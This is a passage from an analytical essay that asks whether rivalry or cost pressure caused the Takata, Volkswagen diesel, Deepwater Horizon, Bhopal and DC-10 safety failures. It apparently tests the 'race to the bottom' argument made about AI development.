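An airbag has to fill within a few hundredths of a second. Its inflator, a small metal canister, holds a propellant that burns to produce gas. In the 1990s Takata used a propellant made from tetrazole, which was expensive and hard to obtain in large quantities. Around 2000 it began selling inflators that used ammonium nitrate, a cheap compound better known as a fertiliser and a mining explosive. No other major airbag maker relied on it as the main propellant.

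Ammonium nitrate absorbs water easily, and its crystals change volume with temperature. Takata added a stabiliser, but most of its early inflators had no drying agent.

1. Over several years, moisture gets into the canister.
2. Daily heating and cooling makes the pressed propellant swell and become porous.
3. In a crash, the flame reaches much more of its surface at once, so it burns too fast.
4. The pressure bursts the canister and drives pieces of metal through the airbag into the person behind it.

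The evidence of competitive pressure is unusually direct, though it comes from former employees of Takata's rival Autoliv, a Swedish-American company. They told the *New York Times* in 2016 that in the late 1990s General Motors had asked Autoliv, its existing supplier, to match the price of a new Takata inflator or risk losing the business. Autoliv's chemists took the inflator apart, found ammonium nitrate in it and refused to use the compound. When they tried a similar mixture, it blew the test equipment apart.

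Autoliv, the careful firm, faced the choice that the race argument describes and resisted the pressure to use a cheaper propellant. It was already the largest airbag maker, so it could survive losing some orders better than a small supplier could. Takata faced a different pressure because it was a challenger using a low price to win customers, and it grew to supply about a fifth of the world's airbags. A monopolist would also have liked a cheaper propellant, but would not have needed it to win contracts. At least one of Takata's engineers, Mark Lillie, says he warned the company in 1999 that the design would kill someone.

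In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud and admitted that for about 15 years it had given carmakers false or altered test results, which hid inflators that had burst or performed badly. The false data defeated the protection that drivers should in theory have had, since carmakers are expert buyers who purchase parts repeatedly. Competition may explain why Takata chose the propellant, but fraud explains much better why so many carmakers installed it. The carmakers still bear some responsibility, because they pressed for low prices and some were slow to act after inflators began to burst. Honda's first recall, in November 2008, covered about 4,000 cars. The first known death in the United States came in May 2009.

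By 2025 NHTSA had confirmed 28 deaths from Takata inflators in the United States, where there were also at least 400 alleged injuries. Others had died abroad, notably in Malaysia and France. Carmakers had recalled about 67 million of the inflators in the United States and about 100 million worldwide. Deaths can continue for years after the last sale because unrepaired inflators become more dangerous with age.

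Takata agreed to pay $1 billion in the criminal case: a $25 million fine, $125 million for victims and $850 million for carmakers. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2017, and a competitor bought most of its business. The recalls cost several times what Takata could pay, so carmakers bore most of the expense. Takata was worth much less than the damage its propellant caused, so liability could not have made it take the full cost into account.

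### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions controls

The Volkswagen case concerns pollution rather than crashes. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. From 2007 the American limit on nitrogen oxides from cars was 0.07 grams per mile, several times stricter than Europe's. Carmakers could trap the gases, which used extra fuel, or neutralise them with a urea solution, which required an extra tank and refills.

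Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and admitted that its engineers had realised in 2006 that they could not build a diesel that both met the new emissions limit and would attract enough American customers. They adapted software to detect emissions tests. Regulators test cars on rollers, following a published sequence of speeds, so the wheels turn but nobody steers. The software checked the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. If these matched a test, it turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Some engineers objected in 2006, but a manager told them to continue and not to get caught.

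Martin Winterkorn, who became Volkswagen's chief executive in 2007, wanted the company to overtake Toyota as the world's largest carmaker by 2018, which meant more than tripling its American sales. Volkswagen advertised "clean diesel" to the buyers who were choosing Toyota's hybrids. But it was trying to expand rather than to stop losing ground to competitors, and it could have stayed out of the American diesel market until it had a legal engine. Mazda did this, repeatedly postponing its American diesel because it could not get the performance it wanted within the emissions limit.

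*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that Volkswagen wanted to beat competitors on price, and the company's admissions fit that. They give little support to the idea that it also wanted to beat them to market, because its engineers struggled with cost and performance, not with a launch date set by a rival.

Buyers had no way to notice the extra pollution, and they benefited because their cars used less fuel or needed less urea. Everyone who lived near a busy road breathed the exhaust. Even an informed buyer would have had little selfish reason to choose a diesel that met emissions limits on the road. In 2015, Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated that the excess emissions would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States. In 2017, Guillaume Chossière and colleagues estimated about 1,200 early deaths across Europe from cars sold in Germany alone. Both estimates come from air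 pollution models, and nobody can identify the victims. Liability law can therefore do little, because no family can show that a particular car killed a relative.

Researchers exposed the cheating by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show Europeans that diesels could be clean under strict American rules, and in 2013 it paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure three cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. A BMW mostly kept within the limit. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, though both passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen misled regulators about the results for more than a year, then confessed in September 2015 after they threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels. As with Boeing, the regulators' most effective threat was to block sales.

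About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Winterkorn resigned within days of the news (Levin, 2015, *Here are some of worst car scandals in history*). Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on buying back cars and related measures in the United States and paid a further $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Its total costs have passed €30 billion. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sent two of them to prison. Yet Volkswagen outsold Toyota in 2016, the year after the scandal, and reached its goal two years early.

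Other makers had similar problems. In 2016 the British government tested 37 popular diesel models, and none met the laboratory limit on the road, although the testers found no other software like Volkswagen's. Many manufacturers had used gaps in the European rules, such as one that let them reduce emissions controls in cold weather. American authorities accused Fiat Chrysler, Daimler and the engine maker Cummins of using illegal software. Daimler agreed in 2020 to pay the US authorities about $1.5 billion, and Cummins agreed in 2023 to a penalty of $1.675 billion.

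This looks more like a race to the bottom than the Boeing, Pinto or Takata cases do, because several competitors made the same kind of cut. But some of them had also agreed not to compete on cleaning their exhaust, where more competition would have meant cleaner air. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler between 2009 and 2014 over the size of their urea tanks. The three companies had assured one another that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required, though all of them had the technology to do it.

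### Three kinds of rivalry

| Case | Evidence that rivals influenced the decision | Did rivals do the same? | Role of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto | Strong for the price and schedule, thin for the tank | American makers used similar layouts, but many importers did not | Contributing cause |
| Takata | Strong, from a competitor's former staff | No major supplier did | Contributing cause, and probably the main reason for the propellant |
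| Volkswagen | Strong for the sales target, less direct for the software | Several did, while Mazda held back | Contributing cause |

In each case the company economised on something that buyers could not inspect and used the savings to offer a visible benefit, such as a low price, a bigger trunk or better mileage. American car buyers had no published crash-test ratings when the Pinto came out, and few if any buyers choose a car for the chemistry of its airbags. Economic theory predicts that firms will cut corners on qualities that buyers cannot observe.

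Competition restrained Volkswagen less than it restrained Ford or Takata, because the pollution from Volkswagen's cars harmed the general public. Ford endangered its own customers, Takata endangered the customers of the carmakers it supplied, and both eventually lost business over it. Volkswagen's customers were angry about the deception and the resale value of their cars, but the pollution harmed their health no more than their neighbours'.

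Regulation mattered as well as competition. Ford had no rear-impact standard to meet, so it could sell the Pinto legally. Volkswagen faced a strict emissions limit that regulators checked with a predictable test, and competition rewarded the firm that was best at passing that test.

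## Were Deepwater Horizon and Bhopal caused by competition or by cost pressure?

Ford, Takata and Volkswagen were competing for customers, but BP was drilling for oil that no rival could get to first. In March 2008 it paid the American government a little over $34 million for the exclusive right to drill in a nine-square-mile block of the Gulf of Mexico, according to *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. Two other companies, Anadarko and MOEX, owned 35% of the well, but as BP's partners.

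BP's team still hurried. On 20 April 2010 its Macondo well blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing eleven men and spilling oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

### How the well blew out

Drillers hold back oil and gas with the weight of drilling mud, a dense fluid that fills the well. If the mud is too light, oil and gas push in, which drillers call a kick. If it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and leaks away. On 9 April the mud at Macondo cracked the rock. The crew plugged the cracks, and BP stopped drilling at 18,360 feet instead of the planned 20,200 because going deeper was unsafe. The well was then stable. BP had found at least 50 million barrels of oil, so it decided to line the well, seal it and leave it for a smaller, cheaper rig to finish. The commission describes what went wrong next:

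1. BP lined the well with a "long string", a single steel casing running from the seabed to the bottom. A shorter liner would have been easier to cement in place. The engineers briefly switched to one, then switched back after a BP expert corrected their computer model.
2. Halliburton, BP's cement contractor, pumped cement down to seal the bottom. BP feared cracking the rock again, so it had Halliburton use a small amount of light, foamed cement and pump it slowly. The cement did not hold.
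3. On the evening of 20 April the crew lowered the pressure in the well to check for leaks. Three times they released the pressure in the drill pipe, and three times it built up again. A supervisor from Transocean, which owned the rig, reportedly blamed a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud pressed on a valve. The crew repeated the test on a different pipe and saw no flow, though the drill pipe still showed 1,400 pounds per square inch. They declared the test a success.
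4. The crew began replacing the heavy mud with seawater, which removed much of the weight holding back the oil and gas. From about 9 p.m. the pressure rose when it should have fallen. Nobody seems to have recognised a kick until mud spewed onto the rig floor some 40 minutes later. The first explosion came at 9:49.
5. The blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves on the seabed, failed to seal the well.

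Investigators disagree about the cement and the blowout preventer. Halliburton's early tests indicated that the foamed cement was unstable, and the commission treats this as a serious warning that the company ignored. In its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana agrees that the cement was unstable but concludes that this did not cause the blowout. It finds that the casing had broken near the bottom and that Halliburton pumped the cement through the break into the wrong place.

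The court also found that poor maintenance had disabled the blowout preventer's automatic system, which would otherwise have sealed the well. The federal Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2014) instead blamed drill pipe that had buckled inside the device, for reasons the industry was largely unaware of. In the CSB's account, the cutting blades probably did close that night but punctured the off-centre pipe, as Mufson (2014) reported in *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures*. Cost pressure could explain skipped maintenance, but not a failure to guard against a hazard that hardly anyone knew about. The commission's chief counsel concluded that the eleven men would have died even if the preventer had worked flawlessly, because gas had already passed it, according to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*.

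### What the shortcuts saved

The rig rented for about $500,000 a day, and the full cost of operating it was roughly twice that, according to evidence from the federal investigations. BP had planned to move the rig to another of its wells on 8 March, 43 days before the blowout. By the time of the blowout, Macondo was about $58 million over its original budget of about $96 million.

The commission lists nine decisions that raised the risk, all of which had a safer alternative. Seven of the decisions saved time, and the commission could not tell whether the other two did. It picked these as examples of risky decisions that might have saved time, so the list does not show that BP always took the faster route. BP's decision to stop drilling 1,840 feet short of the target was cautious. It is also uncertain how much some of the shortcuts mattered.

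| Decision | What it saved | Did it contribute to the blowout? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting 6 centralisers instead of 21 | About 10 hours | Unproven |
| Pumping cement without waiting for the final stability test | Time, though how much is unclear | Disputed: the court thought not |
| Sending home the team that could have checked the cement | Hours of rig time and a fee | Uncertain, because their tools could not examine the bottom of the casing |
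| Using leftover fluids to separate mud from seawater | The cost of disposing of them on land | Possibly, by clogging the pipe used for the second pressure test |
| Removing the mud without adding another barrier | Time | Very probably |

Centralisers keep the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer, calculated that six were too few, and a BP manager had 15 more flown out. John Guide, who led BP's well team, objected that they would take ten hours to install and might snag on other equipment. BP went ahead with six, and the commission thinks the fear of snagging was the deciding reason. Another BP engineer wrote, "who cares, it's done, end of story", and predicted that the cement job would probably be fine.

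A time-saving choice that looked harmless helped make the last decision in the table more dangerous. BP had the Deepwater Horizon install a lockdown sleeve, a device that holds the casing in place, because this rig could do it faster than the next one. The installation required 100,000 pounds of force, which BP planned to get from the weight of 3,000 feet of pipe hung below the sleeve. To leave room for the pipe, BP moved a backup cement plug to 3,300 feet below the seabed. BP's own specialist had recommended about 1,300 feet, and the rules normally allowed no more than 1,000. The regulator approved the deeper plug in less than 90 minutes. Because of the plug's depth, the crew had to remove 3,300 feet of heavy mud from the well before setting it.

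The commission said it could not tell whether anyone had knowingly traded safety for money. Judge Carl Barbier was harsher in the court's findings, ruling that BP had been grossly negligent and had made "profit-driven decisions", as Breslow (2014) reported in *Judge*.

A rough calculation suggests that BP did not knowingly gamble on safety. Ten hours of rig time cost about $400,000, and the disaster eventually cost BP about $65 billion, so saving the ten hours was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than about 1 in 160,000. Like Boeing's managers, BP's engineers probably thought the risk was close to zero, but they had not calculated it. Business Insurance (2011) reported that a federal panel found no evidence that BP had formally assessed the risks of its critical decisions in the last days. The pressure of a $1 million daily bill seems to have discouraged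 people from checking whether the quicker method was safe.

BP's management had other faults. According to the offshore regulator's inquiry, BOEMRE's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), the crew failed to notice a kick for about half an hour on 8 March, and BP did not investigate why. BP had also reorganised its engineers early that year, and the well team's leader complained that he no longer knew what authority he had.

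### Could rivals have pressed BP indirectly?

BP's lease ran for ten years, so the urgency came from the rig and the other BP wells waiting for it. Rivals could still have had some influence through investors, leases or contractors.

Investors compare oil companies with one another. Tony Hayward, who became BP's chief executive in 2007 when the company was lagging behind its peers, cut annual costs by more than $4 billion in 2009. In a loose sense, this was competition for capital, but BP's shareholders would have welcomed lower costs even if BP had been the only oil company. BP also had a poor safety record before Hayward's cuts. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and the Chemical Safety Board partly blamed earlier budget cuts.

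Oil companies also bid against each other for leases, and a company that does not drill in time can lose its block to another bidder. A delay at Macondo could therefore have endangered a different BP lease. This is the most plausible way a rival could have affected the schedule, but the connection would be remote. Competition for the Macondo block itself had not forced BP into a desperate position, since the lease cost less than the later budget overrun.

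BP's contractors had mixed incentives. Transocean was paid by the day, so it had no reason to hurry BP, but it did have a reason to postpone repairs, because a rig under repair usually earns less. Halliburton wanted more work from BP, which may have made its staff reluctant to deliver bad news. Halliburton's Gagliano did warn BP about the centralisers, but he also sent a report that included a failed cement test without pointing out the failure. The commission's account of the blowout does not trace any of these choices to a competing bid.

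Other oil companies might have been just as careless. The commission called the root causes "systemic" and wrote that the mistakes "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry" (quoted in Rusch, *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*), partly because other companies used the same contractors. EESI's *Commission Report Points to Systemic Problems for Offshore Drilling* notes that Halliburton worked on most deepwater drilling in the Gulf. Transocean had also had a warning in December 2009, when gas got into a well under another of its rigs, in the North Sea, after the crew had declared a similar pressure test a success. That crew closed the well in time. Transocean wrote up the lessons but, by its own account, never sent them to the Deepwater Horizon.

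A race to the bottom would produce poor practice throughout an industry, but so would a weak regulator. According to the commission's final report, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate in American waters as in European waters from 2004 to 2009, although many of the same companies operated in both. Competition among those companies can hardly explain the gap, but stricter European regulation might. The comparison is only suggestive, because most of these deaths came from accidents much smaller than a blowout. Not every company behaved like BP, either. In 2006 ExxonMobil abandoned a Gulf well called Blackbeard, after spending nearly $200 million on it, because it judged the pressure too dangerous.

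There is strong evidence of schedule and cost pressure at Macondo, but by the standard applied to the other cases, the evidence that competition caused the blowout is weak.

### What happened to BP and its regulator

The US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in May 2010 and lifted the ban that October. Stopping careful companies along with careless ones was expensive, but no company could use the ban to get ahead of its competitors.

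The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling safety while also leasing the seabed and collecting the revenue. The commission found that the agency's rules did not require the pressure test that the crew misread, and that industry, Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support stronger oversight. The Interior Department broke up the agency, and by late 2011 one bureau handled leasing and another, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), handled safety.

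The department has now reversed this. It began combining the two bureaus in spring 2026 (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*), and a formal order on 10 July created the Marine Minerals Administration. The order keeps existing safety rules in force and directs the new agency to expand its inspection programme, according to Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*. Democrats and environmental groups object that the merger undoes a central reform (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

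The safety rules have changed with each administration. BSEE did not issue a full rule on blowout preventers and well control until 2016. It loosened the rule in 2019, after reportedly granting 1,700 waivers, and tightened it again in 2023, according to Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*. The Interior Department later said the 2019 version had weakened some protections.

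In February 2026 BSEE proposed giving companies 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, and requiring less paperwork. It estimated that this would save the industry $434,412 over ten years (Federal Register, 2026), about what the Deepwater Horizon cost to run for ten hours. The change is small and would not affect the requirements for operating the equipment. Schuler (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules* that a separate proposal in August would loosen the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic.

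The oil industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 inside its main trade association. The commission had wanted a body independent of the industry's lobbyists, like the one through which American nuclear operators police one another. In 2014 the center's director credited a "systems-based approach" with significant strides in safety, according to Drilling Contractor's *CSB report*. The Chemical Safety Board warned that same year that a similar accident could still happen.

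BP paid far more than Boeing or Ford. It pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 2012 and agreed to pay $4 billion in the criminal case. Barbier then assigned it 67% of the fault, Transocean 30% and Halliburton 3% (AFP, 2014). In 2016 BP settled the main government claims for $20.8 billion. Clean-up and private claims made up most of the rest of the $65 billion. Before the blowout, federal law capped an operator's liability for economic damage from a spill at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP waived the cap under heavy political pressure. It was also rich enough to pay, unlike many smaller operators.

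### Bhopal

The pesticide plant at Bhopal was losing money because farmers were not buying enough of its product. Union Carbide India, just over half owned by its American parent, had built the plant to make up to 5,000 tonnes a year of an insecticide called Sevin. Drought and debt had left many farmers unable to afford Sevin, and by 1984 the plant was running at about a quarter of capacity. The company was looking for a way to sell or dismantle it.

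Sevin's ingredients included methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous liquid that reacts violently with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of the chemical. The liquid heated up and boiled, and the gas escaped over the crowded neighbourhoods next to the plant. India's official count is more than 5,000 deaths, and other estimates run to 15,000 or more.

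Several systems should have prevented or limited the leak:

- Managers had shut down the refrigeration unit that kept the tank cold in June, and workers had drained its coolant for use elsewhere.
- The scrubber, which neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda, was on standby.
- The flare tower, which burned off gas, was missing a length of corroded pipe that workers had removed and not yet replaced.
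- The water sprays could not reach the top of the vent from which the gas escaped.

Saving money explains some of this. Managers had also cut the crew that ran the methyl isocyanate unit from twelve to six a shift, shortened training and removed the maintenance supervisor from the night shift. But the short reach of the sprays was a design fault, and the scrubber and flare would probably have been too small for so large a leak even in working order. A cold tank would have made the most difference, because the reaction would have developed more slowly and given the workers more time. Union Carbide had known about problems at the plant since at least 1982, when a team of its American engineers inspected the site and listed serious hazards.

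Union Carbide blames sabotage. Ashok Kalelkar, of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, investigated for the company and argued in 1988 that a disgruntled worker had connected a water hose to the tank, intending only to spoil the batch. His evidence included a missing pressure gauge, altered logs and a witness who remembered a hose near the tank. Former workers and many outside critics think the water came from a crew washing pipes nearby without fitting the metal disc that should have isolated them from the tank. Kalelkar replied that the water could not have travelled that far through closed valves, which is somewhat persuasive. But the company paid for his investigation and has never proved its case against a named worker in court.

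The dispute over sabotage matters less to the question of cost-cutting than it seems. Sabotage could explain how the water got into the tank, but not why the refrigeration was off or why a plant that was barely producing was storing so much methyl isocyanate.

Competition played at most a background part at Bhopal. Some farmers bought cheaper pesticides from other firms, so rivals took a share of the lost sales. But Union Carbide was running down a plant it no longer wanted, not cutting its safety systems to win those farmers back. One competitor, the Israeli company Makhteshim, made the same insecticide by a process that did not use methyl isocyanate. The neglect that Hendrycks and colleagues cite was real, but it is evidence of cost pressure, and little or nothing suggests that Union Carbide was racing its competitors.

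After adjusting for inflation, Deepwater Horizon cost BP more than fifty times what Union Carbide paid to settle the Bhopal claims. An American judge sent the victims' lawsuits to India in 1986, and in 1989 the company settled with the Indian government for $470 million, about a seventh of what India had claimed. That was little more than $800 for each of the roughly 570,000 people whose claims India eventually recognised. India's Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement in 2023. In 2010 an Indian court had sentenced seven former managers to two years in prison for negligence.

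### Why the difference matters for remedies

One way to distinguish cost-cutting from racing is to ask what would have happened if the firm's rivals had slowed down. If Airbus had postponed the A320neo, Boeing would have had more time to design a new aircraft. If every other oil company had stopped drilling in April 2010, BP would still have been paying about $1 million a day for its rig and would have had the same reason to send the testing team home. Likewise, the refrigeration at Bhopal would have stayed off even if pesticide makers had agreed to stop competing.

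Agreements between competitors to slow down, or limits on their number, can therefore help only where rivalry is the problem. A firm under cost pressure needs a reason not to make an unsafe saving, or someone with the power to forbid it. At Macondo, the control could have been a required pressure test with a clear standard for passing, or a regulator who spent more than 90 minutes on the cement plug. At Bhopal, it could have been a limit on how much methyl isocyanate an idle plant could store. State enterprises also have budgets and deadlines, so they may need the same controls.

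Liability is also better suited to preventing cost-cutting than racing, because skipping a precaution usually saves little compared with the damage it can cause, while the prize for winning a race may not be small compared with the damage. A rule that applies to every firm and that inspectors enforce helps with both problems. It stops careless firms from undercutting careful ones, and it stops a firm with no rivals from skipping the same precaution to save money.

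## Do safety failures follow the presence of a rival?

If rivalry explains unsafe products, two firms competing for the same customers should tend to make the same mistakes, and organisations without a competitor should make fewer. Comparing McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed comes close to testing the first prediction, because around 1970 they built very similar airliners for the same airlines. The Challenger and Chernobyl accidents are relevant to the second.

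### Two airliners for one market

In the 1960s American Airlines wanted an airliner that could carry about 250 people across the United States. McDonnell Douglas offered the DC-10 and Lockheed the L-1011 TriStar, both wide-body jets with three engines. Boeing already had the larger 747, and according to *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article on the ethics of the aircraft's design, the market had room for only one of the two new aircraft.

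American used its interest in the TriStar to get a lower price for the DC-10, then chose the DC-10. Lockheed went ahead with the TriStar after orders from Trans World Airlines and Eastern. The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10* reports that McDonnell Douglas was determined to fly first and expected an early start to help it win sales. The DC-10 began carrying passengers in August 1971, almost nine months before the TriStar.

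### A door that only looked locked

The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, so the air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against its latches. Closing it took three steps:

1. An electric motor drove four latches around rollers on the door sill.
2. A worker pulled down an outside handle, which slid a pin behind each latch to hold it.
3. The same handle closed a small vent. If the pins could not slide into place, the vent was supposed to stay open and stop the cabin from pressurising.

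But the mechanism could bend. If the latches stopped short, about 120 pounds of force on the handle would close the vent and turn off the cockpit warning light, even though the pins were not in place.

The cabin floor made this fault much more dangerous. When a door blew out, the hold lost its air at once while the cabin above stayed pressurised. The pressure difference could break the floor, and the cables for the tail controls and the tail engine ran through the floor beams.

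McDonnell Douglas had seen this happen before the DC-10 carried passengers. During a 1970 ground pressure test, a cargo door burst open and the floor collapsed. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reported that the FAA knew of the failure and ordered the company to correct it. The company added the vent.

In May 1972 McDonnell Douglas recommended heavier wiring for the latch motors because three airlines had reported that the motors sometimes failed. Its bulletin mentioned flight delays but not danger, and airlines were free to ignore it. American had not made the change by 12 June, when a worker in Detroit could not close the handle on one of its DC-10s and forced it with his knee. The vent sat crookedly, and he showed it to a mechanic, who let the aircraft leave.

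The door blew out at 11,750 feet, over Windsor, Ontario. The floor partly collapsed, jamming the rudder and cutting off control of the tail engine. The captain, Bryce McCormick, had worried about losing his controls and taught himself in a simulator to steer a DC-10 with its engines, according to Air & Space's *A Tale of Two DC-10s*. He landed back in Detroit. Eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries.

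### The gentleman's agreement

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973) reprints the two recommendations it sent the FAA on 6 July: a handle that nobody could close unless the pins were in place, and vents between the cabin and the hold so that the floor would survive if a door failed. The FAA replied the next day that airlines were checking the doors every 100 flying hours and would modify them within 300 hours, but that complete venting might not be feasible.

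The FAA had already drafted an airworthiness directive, an order with the force of law. McDonnell Douglas proposed to handle the repairs itself through service bulletins instead, and FAA head John Shaffer accepted what became known as a gentleman's agreement.

*DC-10 Case* argues that a public directive would have given Lockheed an advantage, and that the FAA hesitated because it had a duty to promote the aviation industry as well as keep it safe. The FAA's account of the accident also links the agreement to the contest for wide-body sales. Neither quotes a record of Shaffer's reasons, so the link is an inference, though a reasonable one. The agreement is the most likely way competition with Lockheed affected the door. McDonnell Douglas had a strong motive to avoid bad publicity while airlines were still choosing between the two aircraft.

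Dan Applegate ran product engineering at Convair, the subcontractor that made the doors. About two weeks after the Windsor accident, he wrote a memorandum to his superiors saying that the proposed repairs were inadequate and that he expected the design to destroy aircraft during the DC-10's twenty or more years in service. Convair never sent his warning to McDonnell Douglas. Its managers assumed that McDonnell Douglas already knew about the problem, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*. *DC-10 Case* points instead to Convair's contract, under which it had to object at the design stage or pay for later changes. Both explanations may be true, but Convair wasn't competing with Lockheed, and the second explanation is that it wanted to avoid paying for changes.

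On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London with 346 people on board. The rear door blew out at about 11,000 feet. This aircraft was much fuller than the one over Windsor, and its floor collapsed, cutting the crew's control of the tail. The plane hit a forest 77 seconds later, killing everyone on board.

The handle had closed easily in Paris because someone had adjusted the lock pins wrongly. The aircraft also lacked a metal plate that would have stopped anyone from forcing the handle, although McDonnell Douglas's records falsely listed it as fitted before delivery. The FAA therefore doubts that a directive would have prevented the crash. That doubt is fair for the door, but the agreement also left the floor unchanged, and adequate floor vents might have saved the aircraft even with the plate missing. The French investigators judged the modifications insufficient as well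 as incomplete. BEA's *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines* summarises their advice that mandatory directives should take precedence whenever safety is at stake.

The FAA made the door repairs compulsory within four days of the crash. The next year it required every type of wide-body airliner to have stronger floors, more venting or both by the end of 1978. The requirement covered the DC-10, the TriStar, the 747 and the Airbus A300 (FAA 1975).

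### What Lockheed did differently

According to AirlineReporter (2015), an enthusiasts' website, McDonnell Douglas held the DC-10 to a firm budget "even at the expense of safety", while Lockheed developed new technology for the TriStar. The safety accusation is serious, but no company document supports it. The two aircraft's hydraulic systems, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail, are better evidence.

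The DC-10 had three hydraulic systems. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris drained all three. The crew could steer only with the two remaining engines, and 111 of the 296 people on board died in the crash landing. The TriStar had four systems, one of them with a valve that could stop a leak near the tail engine. When the tail engine of an Eastern TriStar broke apart in 1981, it disabled three of the four systems, but the crew landed safely. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that FAA officials mentioned the Eastern flight alongside the Iowa crash. The FAA required a similar valve on the DC-10 only after the Iowa crash.

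The FAA certified the DC-10 and Lockheed's aircraft under the same federal regulations, so Lockheed did not have to meet a stricter standard. The National Academies' *Improving Aircraft Safety* describes those regulations. According to The Air Current, critics thought the DC-10 might have met the letter of the rules but not their spirit.

The TriStar was not safer in every respect. The 1975 order covered its floor too, and a 1992 FAA memorandum, *Modification of Outward Opening Doors on Existing Transport Airplanes*, listed one of its cargo doors among those that needed compulsory repairs. Hundreds of people also died in TriStar accidents, though the worst accidents involved a fire, a distracted crew or a violent downdraught rather than a fault that Lockheed had already seen in a test.

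The DC-10's deadliest crash in the United States owed more to cost-cutting by an airline than by the plane's manufacturer. In May 1979 an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 leaving Chicago, and 273 people died. American's mechanics had been using a forklift to remove each engine together with the pylon that attached it to the wing. This saved more than 200 hours of work but could crack the pylon. McDonnell Douglas knew that Continental Airlines had twice found such cracks, but no rule required it to tell the FAA or American. The plane's design also contributed, because the lost engine had powered the instruments that would have warned the pilots about the damaged wing.

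### Did caution cost Lockheed the contest?

Lockheed sold 250 TriStars, about half of what it needed to break even. McDonnell Douglas sold 386 DC-10s, plus 60 tankers based on the same design. Lockheed lost $2.5 billion on the programme and stopped making passenger aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Why Lockheed Exited The Passenger Aircraft Market*. This looks like a careful firm losing to a careless one, as the race argument predicts.

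The timing suggests otherwise. American Airlines chose the DC-10 before either aircraft had flown, and price was an important part of the negotiation. Lockheed then relied on a single engine, the RB211, which Rolls-Royce was still developing. The engine's cost bankrupted Rolls-Royce on 4 February 1971. *Rolls-Royce Declares Bankruptcy* (Heitmann, 2023) attributes the collapse to the attempt to build a radically new design. Lockheed had to stop final assembly, and it could not easily switch engines because the duct that fed air to the tail engine was too narrow for the alternatives. The British government rescued Rolls-Royce, and the US government guaranteed Lockheed's loans.

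The Rolls-Royce engine hurt Lockheed again a few years later. General Electric soon had a more powerful engine ready for a long-range DC-10. Rolls-Royce took years to match it, and airlines that wanted to fly across oceans had little reason to wait.

Caution may have put Lockheed at a slight disadvantage, because some of the advanced equipment that made the TriStar expensive, such as its automatic landing system, improved safety. But the long delay came from the engine, which Lockheed had chosen for its power and fuel economy. Lockheed lost because of this commercial and technical gamble, not because it took time to fix the doors.

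The sales figures overstate what McDonnell Douglas gained, because splitting the market weakened it too. When Boeing and Airbus moved on to large twin-engine aircraft, McDonnell Douglas could afford only a revised DC-10.

McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed faced the same competition, so competition alone doesn't explain why the DC-10 had three vulnerable hydraulic systems and Lockheed's aircraft had better protection. The explanation must lie inside the companies, such as in their budgets, their engineers or their attitude to new technology. Airbus likewise faced the same kind of pressure as Boeing but didn't produce an equivalent of MCAS. Comparing the DC-10 with Lockheed's aircraft doesn't show, however, whether McDonnell Douglas would have been more careful without a rival. *DC-10 Case* suggests it might have been, and the hurry to fly first makes that plausible.

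Boeing's 747 gives some reason to doubt that safety failures follow the presence of a rival, because it had no close competitor. No other manufacturer sold an airliner that large, although the DC-10 and TriStar competed with it on some routes. In February 1989 a 747's cargo door opened near Honolulu and nine passengers fell to their deaths. The NTSB partly blamed Boeing and the FAA for acting too slowly after a similar incident on a Pan Am 747 in 1987. Much the same had happened with the DC-10 that crashed near Paris fifteen years earlier.

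### Challenger

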